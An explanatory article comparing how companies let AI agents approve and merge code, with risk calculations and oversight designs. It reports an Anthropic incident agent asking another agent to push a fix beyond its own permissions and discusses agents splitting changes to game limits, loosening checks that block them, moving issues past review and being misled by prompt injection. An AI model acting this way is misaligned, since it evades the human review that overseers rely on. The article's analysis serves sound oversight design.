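In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes the AI approver at Customer.io, which sells customer-messaging software. The system first rates each change's complexity by the number of lines, files and components involved. It then raises the rating if the change touches a risky area such as permissions or encryption. If the change touches several such areas, the riskiest one counts.

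The system then looks at evidence that the change is safe, such as tests, a plan for undoing it or a switch that can turn the new feature off. It requires little evidence for a routine edit and a lot for one that spans several components. Changes to the overall architecture or infrastructure, and changes that break existing uses, always go to a person. The order matters because good tests don't make a complicated change simple. If the system combined complexity and evidence into one score, the agent that wrote the change could offset a risky design by adding dozens of easy tests.

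Bates describes a fault that the system caught. A developer wrote a background job to find inactive users. The job needed three facts about each user, so the developer passed an existing data object containing them to an outside service. The tests passed, but the object also contained each user's full record, including their name and email address, and the service stored everything it received. The system traced the object's contents, detected the leak and sent the change to a person.

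The approver accepts over 60% of Customer.io's pull requests. Bates reports more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months and no production incidents.

### Authors adapt to the policy

Engineers who can get approval within minutes have a strong reason to write changes that the policy accepts. At Assembled, another customer-support software company, engineers began adding test results and screenshots to their pull requests because the approver required them. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that this improved even the changes that people still reviewed. Intercom set its size limit partly to encourage small changes, which are easier to understand and undo.

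The same incentive could lead an engineer, or an agent told to get its work merged, to evade a size limit by splitting a 600-line redesign into four 150-line changes. Each might be harmless by itself, but nobody would review the whole design. Assembled tracks how often each engineer requests and receives automatic approval, and talks to the heaviest users, partly to find out whether they are gaming the policy. A gate could also add up the lines that one author has changed in the same files over the past week.

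A policy that is too strict fails less visibly. Wang found that engineers stopped asking for automatic approval after a couple of rejections, so the team no longer learned where the rules were wrong. Assembled's first policy had this problem, which the team discovered by starting with a small group of testers and checking every decision itself.

### How much the companies' figures can show

| Company | Changes approved by AI | Bad outcomes reported | True rate could be as high as |
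|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (pilot) | Just over 100 | No reverts | 3% |
| Customer.io | Just over 500 | No production incidents | 0.6% |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.45% |
| Ona | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Customer.io's limit is lower than Intercom's, but it applies to a much rarer event. If one in 1,000 of its changes would cause an incident with human review, 500 changes would produce no incidents 61% of the time. If AI approval doubled that risk, they would still produce none 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 changes without an incident. Vercel would reach that number of changes in about 13 weeks if 58% of its 400 weekly pull requests merge without review, so it should by now have enough data to publish a much stronger result.

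All these companies chose to publish, and they have reasons to report success. Vercel and Ona sell AI tools for developers, Intercom sells an AI agent, and Customer.io's article ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. Their reports could all be accurate and still give a misleading overall picture. If 20 companies each tried automatic approval on 100 changes, with a true revert rate of 1%, about seven would see no reverts (20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), and those seven would be the most likely to write about it.

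Wang's account is more convincing in this respect because it includes a failure rate. Assembled's approver accepted 43% of merged changes in the three weeks after its full launch, while reverts stayed at 0.8% of all pull requests. Wang points out that this was not a randomised trial and that three weeks is too short, since customers may report a bug long after the merge.

Together, the accounts make it unlikely that automatically approving small, carefully selected changes causes frequent and obvious failures. They can't show that it is as safe as human review, because no company randomly assigned similar changes to the two methods.

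### A model's judgement or a fixed list of paths

A list of protected paths is free to run, gives the same answer every time, and isn't affected by descriptions or hidden instructions. But it would have let Customer.io's data leak through unless somebody had listed the file containing the background job. It also requires human review of harmless edits, such as a corrected comment in a payment file, and goes out of date when developers move code.

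A model that sees enough of the code can judge what a change does, wherever it occurs. Vercel's classifier reads only the changed lines and the author's description of them, so it would probably have passed the web shop's rounding error, which looked like a display fix. Intercom's agents, which follow a change into other files, would have had a better chance of catching it. Even a model with access to all the code can miss errors or be misled by a description, and a model update can suddenly change its judgements.

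Size is a useful third signal, though companies disagree about it. North argues that risk has almost nothing to do with the number of lines. A 12-line database change can lock a table with 50 million rows and stop the service, while 3,000 lines generated by a tool may be harmless. Size alone is therefore a bad rule, but Meta's researchers found that the number of changed lines was among the best predictors of an outage.

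Suppose 60 out of 100 dangerous changes touch listed paths, and the model recognises 98% of those and 83% of the other 40. It does better on the listed paths because a folder named "payments" is an obvious clue.

| What sends a change to a person | Dangerous changes caught | Caught if the author always fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 60 | 60 |
| Model only | 92 | 0 |
| List or model | 93 | 60 |

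In normal use, the list catches only about one change that the model misses, so it is mainly useful as protection if the model fails. The model caught 33 changes that the list would have missed.

To get both benefits, the list has to come first, and the model must be able to add a human review but never remove one. Rewind works this way. Its reviewer agents report their findings, and a short conventional program combines these with a file of fixed rules to decide. To write the rules, the company had an AI model search each repository for sensitive paths. People then checked every suggestion, discarded some and added paths the model had missed. Any change to the rules file needs human approval, so neither an author agent nor the reviewer agents can loosen the rules by themselves.

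## OpenAI: a product built with no required human review

At Rewind, a person must approve any change to the rules that decide what merges. One team at OpenAI doesn't require even that. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has written every line, including the tests, the CI configuration and the tools that check the code. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

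### A million lines in five months

The team began with an empty repository in late August 2025. It banned handwritten code so that the engineers would have to build whatever the agents needed to work reliably. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed this work, and the team has since grown to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and some outsiders are testing an early version. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but nobody built a handwritten version to compare.

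The engineers stopped trying to read everything because there was too much to read. Over 150 days, 1,500 pull requests average ten a day, and a million lines average nearly 6,700 a day. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them all would take almost 17 hours a day, or more than five and a half for each of three engineers, weekends included. Some of those lines are documentation, which is quicker to read, but the total leaves out code that the agents wrote and later replaced.

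The average pull request added about 670 lines, over four times Intercom's limit for automatic approval. A few very large early changes may account for much of that average.

### What took the place of a reviewer

An engineer describes a task in a prompt. Codex writes the change, reviews it and asks other agents to review it too. It then answers their comments, revises the code and repeats the process until all the reviewer agents approve the change.

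This loop has the same weakness as rerunning a flaky test until it passes. If a reviewer agent notices a certain fault in 60% of its reviews, a single review misses it 40% of the time. If the author agent keeps rewriting the code without removing the fault and requesting another review, the chance that at least one of three reviews misses it is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. Fixing the fault avoids the problem, and Codex presumably does so in most cases. A team can also keep each finding on a list until an agent shows that the fault is gone, though Lopopolo doesn't mention such a list.

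Codex can also check its work by using the product. Each change gets its own running copy of the application, with its own logs and timing measurements, and Codex operates this copy through a browser. To fix a reported bug, Codex reproduces it, records a video of the failure, edits the code, and records a second video of the same steps working. If an engineer asks for a start-up time below 800 milliseconds, Codex can measure whether it has met the target. But these checks cover only what the agent tries. With the web shop's "stay signed in" fix, an agent that had misread the issue would have ticked the box and recorded a video that appeared to show the fix working.

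Other automated checks enforce the structure of the code. The team divides each part of the product into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allows dependencies between them in one direction only. Features that every part needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. If a change breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for the agent to fix it. Such a rule could have stopped the web shop's payment code from using a price function that belonged to the user interface. But Codex wrote these checks too, and the reviewer agents are the only safeguard Lopopolo describes against an agent loosening a check that blocks its own change.

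Code that passed these checks could still be messy, because Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their standards, such as using a shared function instead of writing a new one, and scheduled agents to check regularly for violations. These agents grade each area of the code and open small pull requests with fixes. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute before they merge automatically.

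### When fixing costs less than waiting

The repository has few gates that can block a merge. When a test fails by chance, the team often lets the work continue and reruns the test later. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so waiting for a person causes long delays, while mistakes can be corrected quickly.

A rough calculation shows when this holds. If 5% of changes still contain a fault after the agents' checks, and a person who spends 15 minutes on each change finds half of those faults, the team must spend ten hours reading 40 changes to stop one fault. This team's changes average 670 lines, so reading 40 of them at 400 lines an hour would take about 67 hours. That time is wasted if colleagues would notice the fault the same day and an agent could repair it in an hour, but even 67 hours is worth spending to prevent a leak of customers'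 records.

The argument therefore suits a new internal product, whose users can report a broken page and wait for the repair, and whose developers can quickly revert a bad change. It fails for harm that a revert can't undo, such as deleted data or a leaked password, and for faults that nobody notices. Even an internal tool can cause such harm if it has access to confidential files, and Lopopolo doesn't say what data this product handles.

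Lopopolo adds that the policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced few changes. But a high output also makes a hidden fault harder to correct. At ten merges a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week is followed by 70 more changes. Some of them may depend on the faulty code, so a revert would break them, and Codex may have copied the mistake elsewhere. Faults stay easy to correct only if somebody finds them quickly, and agents that look for untidy code may not find them.

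OpenAI is more cautious where a mistake would affect more people. When ChatGPT slows down, agents investigate the cause and propose a fix, but an engineer reviews the fix. The agents handled more than 1,700 such investigations in just over three months and found the cause in over 600. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a guide for customers, likewise has an engineer decide whether to apply a security fix.

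### Symphony: agents that take work from the tracker

Codex wrote the code, so the engineers' attention became the limit. Most could manage three to five agent sessions at once before they lost track. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, describe the team's solution, a program called Symphony that starts an agent for every open task in the issue tracker Linear. OpenAI published it in April 2026, mainly as a specification from which other teams' agents can build their own version.

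With the specification's default settings, Symphony checks the tracker every 30 seconds. It looks for issues marked "Todo" or "In Progress", skips new ones that depend on unfinished work, and sorts the rest by priority and then by age. It runs up to ten agents at once, each in its own folder. If an agent crashes, Symphony tries again after 10 seconds and doubles the wait after each further crash, up to five minutes. It restarts agents that have shown no activity for five minutes, and stops an agent if someone closes its issue. A successful run may end with the issue marked "Human Review" instead of "Done".

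For a large job, an agent first writes a plan. Once a person is happy with the plan, the agent splits it into issues, and Symphony starts each one when the issues it depends on are finished. Agents also file new issues about problems they notice, and people can assess and schedule those issues later.

In the web shop, Kim authorised an agent by adding a label. With Symphony, marking an issue "Todo" is enough, and who wrote the issue doesn't affect whether it is selected. OpenAI's product manager and designer now request features this way without opening the code, and they get back a review package that includes a video of the feature working.

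The "Human Review" status is also weaker than a required approval because it exists only in the tracker, where the agents usually change the status of issues themselves. An optional tool lets them send any command to Linear with Symphony's credentials. Unless the code-hosting platform separately requires an approval, an agent that makes a mistake or is misled could move its issue past the review stage and merge the change. The specification leaves approval rules to each team. Symphony reads the agents' instructions and some of their security settings from WORKFLOW.md, a file in the repository, and applies any edit without a restart, so that file belongs on the critical path.

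On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks with Symphony. The increase is a poor measure of how much useful work the teams finished, because one issue can lead to several pull requests and the teams started many experiments that they wouldn't have tried before. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't say how many teams saw such a rise or give figures on reverts or faults. They report that agents sometimes missed the point of a task completely because nobody was there to correct them midway. Engineers still use interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and those that need experienced judgement.

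The engineer who built Symphony also tried it on a simple to-do app that had none of the team's preparation for agents. One agent kept inventing features, and others built them. frantic.im's *Building Symphony* calls the result "total chaos", with agents breaking each other's work and getting stuck on conflicting edits. A single stress test is weak evidence, but it suggests the team's results depend heavily on the checks and documentation around the agents.

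### A reviewer agent that can block a merge

An OpenAI reviewer agent examines every pull request in the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it can search the whole repository and run code, which helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. They deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. By their reckoning, the value of a comment is:

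P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Reporting a finding that is 60% likely to be right saves an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. For a finding that is 20% likely to be right, the average is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

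That is sensible when the reviewer assists a person. If nobody else reads the change, leaving out the comment means accepting a one-in-five chance of a bug, possibly a serious one. A reviewer agent that replaces people should report many more of its suspicions, because having another agent check them takes little effort. Developers can adjust how readily the agent reports suspicions through its instructions, but Lopopolo doesn't say which setting the product team uses.

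The reviewer also uses the same model as the agent that writes the code. When Trębacz and colleagues tested it on known bugs, it found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, however much computing it could use. The reviewer and Codex may miss the same kinds of bugs, or Codex may already have removed its easier bugs, leaving the harder ones. The test can't show which explanation is right, because it used only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. It therefore left out any bug that both generations of reviewer miss.

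The difference was smaller in daily use. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. These figures are a year old, and newer models probably find more bugs. The figures also measure how often a comment was useful, not how many bugs the reviewer didn't comment on.

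By September 2026 OpenAI had given an AI reviewer the power to block merges, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of a news article. Every pull request now goes through an automated security review. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and helped write the earlier account of the reviewer, described the system on a podcast. According to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, a Chinese news report on the interview, Sottiaux called OpenAI's review models superhuman at judging correctness and security. He said they can follow a chain of dependencies to a logical error that would take a human reviewer hours to find. He also said that OpenAI sometimes has 100 agents contribute to one project over a weekend, producing far more work than people could review in that time.

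Neither report covers how often the reviewer blocks a change, how often it is wrong or whether an engineer can overrule it. A reviewer that can only block is fairly safe to add, because its mistakes delay good changes but don't remove any existing check. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people may come to assume a change is good because the reviewer didn't block it, and they call the reviewer a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgement. Cloudflare's reviewer agents can also approve clean code.

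### The argument for ending required review

Lopopolo cautions that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in their own repositories. Monperrus argues more generally that people no longer need to review most changes.

Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it can't last, because the queue keeps growing while people approve whatever looks plausible. Human review also takes as much time as ever, with developers at large organisations spending 10% to 15% of their hours on it, but as reviewer agents improve, they leave fewer faults for a person to find. Monperrus believes that for routine changes human review already takes more time than it is worth, and that agents should therefore approve most merges on the basis of test coverage, security scans and a record of their reasoning. The agents would call in a person when they are unsure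 or when a change crosses a risk threshold.

The earlier calculation supports part of this. If better agents cut the share of faulty changes from 5% to 1%, a person must spend 50 hours reading 200 changes to stop one fault. Few teams would spend that long to prevent a misspelt label, but it may still be worthwhile for payment code. Monperrus allows for this by leaving much of the critical path to people, which makes the proposal closer to Vercel's sorting by risk than to the OpenAI product, where no kind of change requires human review.

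Monperrus also leaves a change to people if its correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception is hard to apply because an agent can't easily detect that a requirement is missing. The "stay signed in" issue, for example, didn't mention shared computers. The web shop caught that mistake only because the login code had an owner, and in an ordinary file the same kind of mistake would have been merged.

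Monperrus's conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, where the best agents solved more than 70% of the tasks by late 2025. That result shows that agents can write patches that pass tests, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such patches. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but GitHub's typically take 4 to 12 minutes, and a second run can find bugs that the first one missed.

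Monperrus proposes reviewer models that specialise in security to catch security flaws that the author and reviewer agents might both miss. To catch missed faults in general, Monperrus would require several reviewers, possibly based on different models, to agree, and would train them to admit when they are unsure. In GitHub's tests, using different models helped, but only by about five percentage points. Anthropic, the subject of the next section, divides the work among several narrow reviewers. Monperrus concedes that prompt injection is harder to address. It is a bigger problem, though, for a public project than for OpenAI's internal product.

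### Who still understands the code

Monperrus cites Microsoft research which concluded that the main value of review is sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable, rather than finding bugs. If that is right, evidence that agents find bugs as well as people do doesn't address the more important benefit. Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change when it merges, and that pair programming and mentoring can replace some of the informal conversation that would disappear without human review.

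The OpenAI team has tried to solve this by keeping its knowledge in the repository, since agents can't use what people agreed in a chat or remember from a meeting. The team began with one long instruction file, which left the agents less room for the task and soon went out of date. Now a file of about 100 lines points to a folder of design documents, plans and records of decisions. Automated checks confirm that the documents link to each other correctly, and an agent looks for any that no longer match the code.

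A new colleague can read those documents too, but nobody has to. Required review at least makes one other person open each change. For every one of the million lines to be known by at least one person, each of the seven engineers would have to know roughly 143,000 lines. In an outage, they might have to rely on an agent to explain the code that failed, and that agent might use the same model that wrote it.

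Sottiaux wants people to discuss what a change is for before anyone writes it, and to leave correctness and security to the agents. Such a discussion can stop a team from building the wrong thing, but it wouldn't have prevented the data leak at Customer.io. The plan there, to find inactive users, was reasonable. The problem was an object the developer chose while writing the code.

### No published defect rate

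OpenAI's product would be a good test of Monperrus's argument, but Lopopolo gives no figures on bugs, reverts or incidents. One of the few clues to the code's quality is that the engineers used to spend a fifth of their week cleaning up poor code. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no numbers and are describing the whole company, not just this product. Lopopolo also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

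The share of pull requests that repair an earlier one, and how long each fault stayed in the main branch, would be better measures than the revert rate, which would show little because the team usually corrects a fault with another change. If 300 of the 1,500 pull requests were repairs and most came within hours, the case for few gates would look strong. If most came after three weeks, corrections would be much more burdensome than Lopopolo suggests.

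That measure would still miss faults that nobody has found. To estimate how common those are, engineers could read a random sample of 150 merged changes. If they found no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults would probably be below 2% of changes (3 ÷ 150), assuming they noticed every one in the sample. If the changes were of average size for the team, reading them would take about 250 hours, or roughly one working week for each of the seven engineers.

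## Anthropic: sorting the codebase by risk and testing after the merge

Anthropic has different rules for different parts of its code, whereas the OpenAI product team follows one rule throughout its repository. Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In some codebases people must approve every change, while in others Claude may review and merge a change by itself. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes the system from the security team's side. The team worries mainly about agents that an outsider has misled or taken over, malicious code in dependencies, and a growing volume of ordinary security bugs.

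### How many people must approve

Clinton says that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, but doesn't name the codebases. The team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is more specific. Anthropic's Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that a classifier reads each change and decides whether it needs no human approval, one or two. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the same account, lists examples:

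| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features that only employees can use, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater and Claude's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

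A feature flag is a switch that turns new code on or off without a new release. The team keeps a list of file paths where changes always need human review, and a second classifier, which is a model, can require review of other changes even when their risk level does not. The owners of each part of the code decide which low-risk changes may merge on automated checks alone.

One approval seems too few for the updater. It installs new versions on users' machines, so a fault in it could stop the fix from reaching them.

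The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. An engineer could then ask Claude for a change and have it merged without a second person looking at it, which leaves the separation of duties to the agents. The team also has no automatic mechanism to tighten the approval rules when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved.

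### Several narrow reviewers

When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, several reviewer agents examine it. Each concentrates on one narrow task, such as finding missing permission checks, and can look up related code and past incidents. Clinton adds that if one reviewer makes a mistake or falls under an attacker's control, another can catch the problem.

Clinton also says that these agents don't share blind spots, which is doubtful if they all run on Claude. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that the Claude Code team's process includes no other company's model. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. An attacker's text in a changed file could also mislead every agent that reads it. Anthropic also runs conventional security scanners, which are more independent because they don't rely on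 a language model's judgement.

A second look by Claude might also have found some of the 29 bugs, so they don't prove that a different model is needed. One pull request for an internal Anthropic tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so much of the later work was finding bugs that earlier rounds had missed. To separate the effect of a different model from that of a second look, paddo would have to run Claude again on the same 51 changes.

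The Claude Code team has since changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that pass after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The team considers catching bugs more important than saving rounds and tracks both, but it has published only the figures for rounds. Those figures would also improve if the reviewer reported fewer bugs.

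### A proof for every finding

Clinton's reviewers must write a proof that each finding is valid. For the web shop's rounding error, the proof could be the order of screws that became €5 more expensive. On the Claude Code team, other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes become comments. An open finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes it with a reason.

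Requiring more votes removes more false findings but also discards more real ones. Suppose three agents vote independently, and each accepts 80% of real findings and 20% of false ones. Requiring two votes keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones. Requiring all three removes almost all the false findings but also discards 49% of the real ones (1 − 0.8³). That loss matters most for low-risk changes, because no person will look for the findings the agents discarded.

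### What the published figures leave out

According to Clinton, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has grown from 16% to 54%. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported the same figures in March 2026, when Anthropic first offered its reviewer to customers. They therefore predate most of the growth in merges described below. The reviewer commented on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

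These figures show that the reviewer comments more often than people did, and that engineers rarely object. They don't show how many comments led to a fix, how serious the bugs were or how many the reviewer missed. A program that commented on every pull request would score 100%, even if its comments were useless. Engineers may also ignore a wrong comment without marking it as wrong.

Reviewing every change is expensive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the average price for customers at $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing 30,000 changes a day once each would cost $450,000 to $750,000 daily, although Anthropic presumably pays less to run its own model. Clinton expects the total cost to keep growing as the cost of each review falls.

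Anthropic also judged that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. That is a useful addition to the checks in place at the time. But all of these bugs had got past those earlier checks, so the result can't show whether agents would also catch the bugs that people used to stop.

Suppose a company's changes contain 120 dangerous bugs. Human reviewers stop 90, the other 30 cause incidents, and agents would have caught 10 of those 30.

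| Who reviews | Dangerous bugs that get through |
|---|---|
| People only | 30 |
| People and agents | 20 |
| Agents only, if they catch 90% of what people caught | 29 |
| Agents only, if they catch 70% of what people caught | 47 |

Adding agents clearly helps in this example. Whether they can replace people depends on the 90 bugs that never became incidents, and Anthropic has published nothing about them.

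The Claude Code team's best-known result is that its merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, going from 20 reverts in 1,000 merges to 24 in 2,000 would cut the share by 40%. The team can also switch off a faulty feature with its flag, which may not count as a revert. The figures cover all the team's changes, so they can't show how the ones that nobody approved turned out.

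### New reviewers on trial, and a sample for people

A new reviewer agent at Anthropic starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where it posts comments for people to approve and has no authority of its own. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past the agent, which measures how often it misses something. Clinton doesn't say what share it must catch before it gains authority.

Once an agent can approve changes, Anthropic logs each approval with the signals and reasoning behind it. The security team treats its agents as possible insider threats, and its monitoring system raises an alert when one behaves improperly. The logs should let investigators reconstruct what information an agent had, though a model's stated reasoning isn't always what drove its decision.

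People then check a sample of the automated approvals, with more weight on risky changes. Clinton doesn't give the sample's size, but checking 1% of 30,000 merges a day would mean 300 daily reviews. At 15 minutes each, they would take 75 hours, or full-time work for more than nine people.

If an agent makes the same mistake in 50 of the day's changes, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the reviewer notices the mistake only half the time, the chance of discovering it falls to 22%. If the agent repeats the mistake in 50 changes every day, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them within five days is about 92%. A mistake that occurs in a single change has only a 1% chance of being in the sample.

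Weighting the sample changes these odds without adding any reading. In this comparison, a classifier has rated 3,000 of the 30,000 changes as riskier:

| Sample of 300 changes | Chance of including a fault found in 50 riskier changes | Chance of including a fault found in 50 other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all changes | 39% | 39% |
| 5% of the riskier changes, 0.56% of the others | 92% | 24% |

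The weighted sample is much better if the classifier correctly identifies which changes are risky, but worse if it doesn't, so a company should keep sampling some changes that its classifier labels harmless.

If people checked 1,500 randomly chosen changes in a week and found nothing serious, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 0.2%, or 60 changes a day at this volume. Sampling can reveal that a reviewer agent has become unreliable, but it can't stop most individual faults. If the check comes after release, those faults may already have reached users.

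Anthropic also tests rules that should always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data". These tests can trigger extra human reviews, and they could catch omissions such as the missing check on the invoice page.

### Why the queue stopped working

Most of Anthropic's code is in a single repository, its monorepo. Anthropic (2026) reports that merges there grew from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure appears to be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9.

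At 30,000 merges a day, a change arrives every 2.9 seconds on average. If the tests take ten minutes, a merge queue that tests one combination at a time can merge only 144 changes a day.

Testing many combinations at once helps, but the queue would need to run about 208 of them at any moment (600 ÷ 2.88). Each combination assumes that everything ahead of it will pass. If 1% of the changes fail, the chance that none of the 208 ahead fails is 0.99²⁰⁸, or about 12%. Nearly nine in ten changes would need testing at least twice, which adds more work.

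Anthropic replaced Git, the standard program for storing and merging versions of code, with its own system, Scion. Seven people built Scion and the related tools, and completed the move in five months. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, Scion accepts thousands of changes in parallel, which would be impossible with a queue that locks the whole repository. Anthropic now concentrates on automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the conflicts that result.

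Reviewer agents still examine each pull request before the merge, and Anthropic's *Claude on call*, published in August, says that every change passes the same CI gates. The test of how changes work together now happens after the merge.

Scion can also restrict access to individual directories, and the company's review tool can distinguish edits to comments from changes to sensitive logic. A team could require human review when the logic of its payment code changes, but not when someone only corrects a comment there.

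### What a gate before deployment protects

Because the main gate is just before deployment, a bad combination of changes can enter the main branch without reaching customers if the tests detect it. Anthropic runs releases in a staging environment, a copy of the live service, where outside testers attack major launches. It is also adding continuous AI scans there to look for faults in how services interact.

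The people and programs that use the main branch before deployment have less protection. Developers and author agents may start work from a broken version. CI at Anthropic copies code about 25 million times a day, although not every copy is of the newest version. Research jobs also use the monorepo, and a bug could spoil an experiment even if the code is never deployed. A malicious change could do harm as soon as a build machine runs it.

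Finding the cause of a failure also becomes harder. If CI tests the main branch every ten minutes, each test covers about 208 new changes. A single faulty change can be found in about eight runs by repeatedly halving the group. Those runs take 80 minutes if done one after another. Nearly 1,700 more changes merge in that time, and some may depend on the faulty one. Running the tests in parallel is faster but uses more computing power.

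Danjou, who sells merge queues, objects to giving up the queue in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, because it is the one place where a team still decides what may enter the main branch. Danjou would instead make queues faster and run them in parallel. If a team could divide the repository into 50 independent areas, each queue would have about four changes in testing instead of 208, with a 96% chance that none of the four fails. Truly independent areas are hard to find, however. In the web shop, for example, the price function was in the interface folder, but the payment code depended on it.

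Few companies need to make this choice yet. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that its customers pushed code 50% more often than a year earlier. By contrast, Anthropic's merges grew more than tenfold in about four months. The Claude Code team, whose code is in a separate repository, still uses a merge queue.

### One agent asks another to push its fix

When an alert fires at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. It cannot deploy the fix. Clinton says it can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs.

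After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude agent that could write code on Slack and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this. A human review gate caught the attempt, as the company had intended.

The agent gained no new permissions. It used its permission to post messages to reach an agent that could do more, so it could bring about more than its own three permissions allowed. Clinton concludes that the limits on an agent must account for its access to other agents. These limits should restrict access and actions rather than rely on instructions or on assumptions about what a model can do, since those may fail with the next version.

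An outsider could exploit the same route. Production logs often contain text that users typed, so a prompt injection there might mislead the incident agent, which could then pass the request to another agent with more permissions. If the change looked low-risk and belonged to a codebase where Claude may merge by itself, it might be merged without human review.

One remedy is to apply the sender's limits to each request. If the incident agent asked for something it may not do itself, an agent that can write code would then refuse or send the request to a person. Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic enforces such a rule. The company gives agents single-purpose identities with minimal permissions, logs the messages between them and has them communicate in the same channels as people. Agents there now routinely talk to each other on Slack, so somebody still has to notice when a conversation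 is unusual.

The practice varies. In *Claude on call*, an engineer on the CI team describes an agent that runs with the engineer's own permissions and can gradually release changes behind feature flags. The agent can do much more than its job requires, and its actions may be hard to distinguish from the engineer's.

### Who owns the final approval

Clinton writes that human engineers focus on directing the work and "owning final approval", but also mentions code that Claude reviews and merges. Both can be true if they describe different codebases, or if owning an approval means being responsible for the result without having examined the change. Anthropic's other accounts from 2026 suggest that both explanations are partly right.

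In March, Anthropic said of the new code review product it was selling that approving a pull request was "still a human call". In June, Fung (2026) wrote in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that the Claude Code team wanted people to review legal risks, security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system. According to Willison's notes on a July interview, Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product pull requests, while people still reviewed critical changes. By October, the team required no human approval for low-risk changes.

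According to the August account, every pull request on the CI team has a named human owner and every change requires approval. The account doesn't say that a person must give the approval, though the on-call engineer does review and merge the fixes Claude proposes during an incident. The Scion team still reviews every change to its own system, but according to Second Thoughts, a newsletter that quotes the team's account, the team examines the purpose of a change and no longer reads every line.

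A human approval can also involve very little review. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says of a product experiment he asked Claude Tag to run, "I stamped the pull request, but the rest was just Claude." The merge record would show a person's approval whether Cherny stamped the change or spent an hour reading the code.

### The August sprint

The strongest example of people keeping final approval is a project to speed up claude.ai and the Claude desktop app. Engineers made both about three times faster in two weeks in August, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*. Claude found the slow code and wrote the fixes, with more than 150 threads of work running at once. The engineers approved every one of the more than 3,000 changes, and the team reported no customer-facing incident or rollback.

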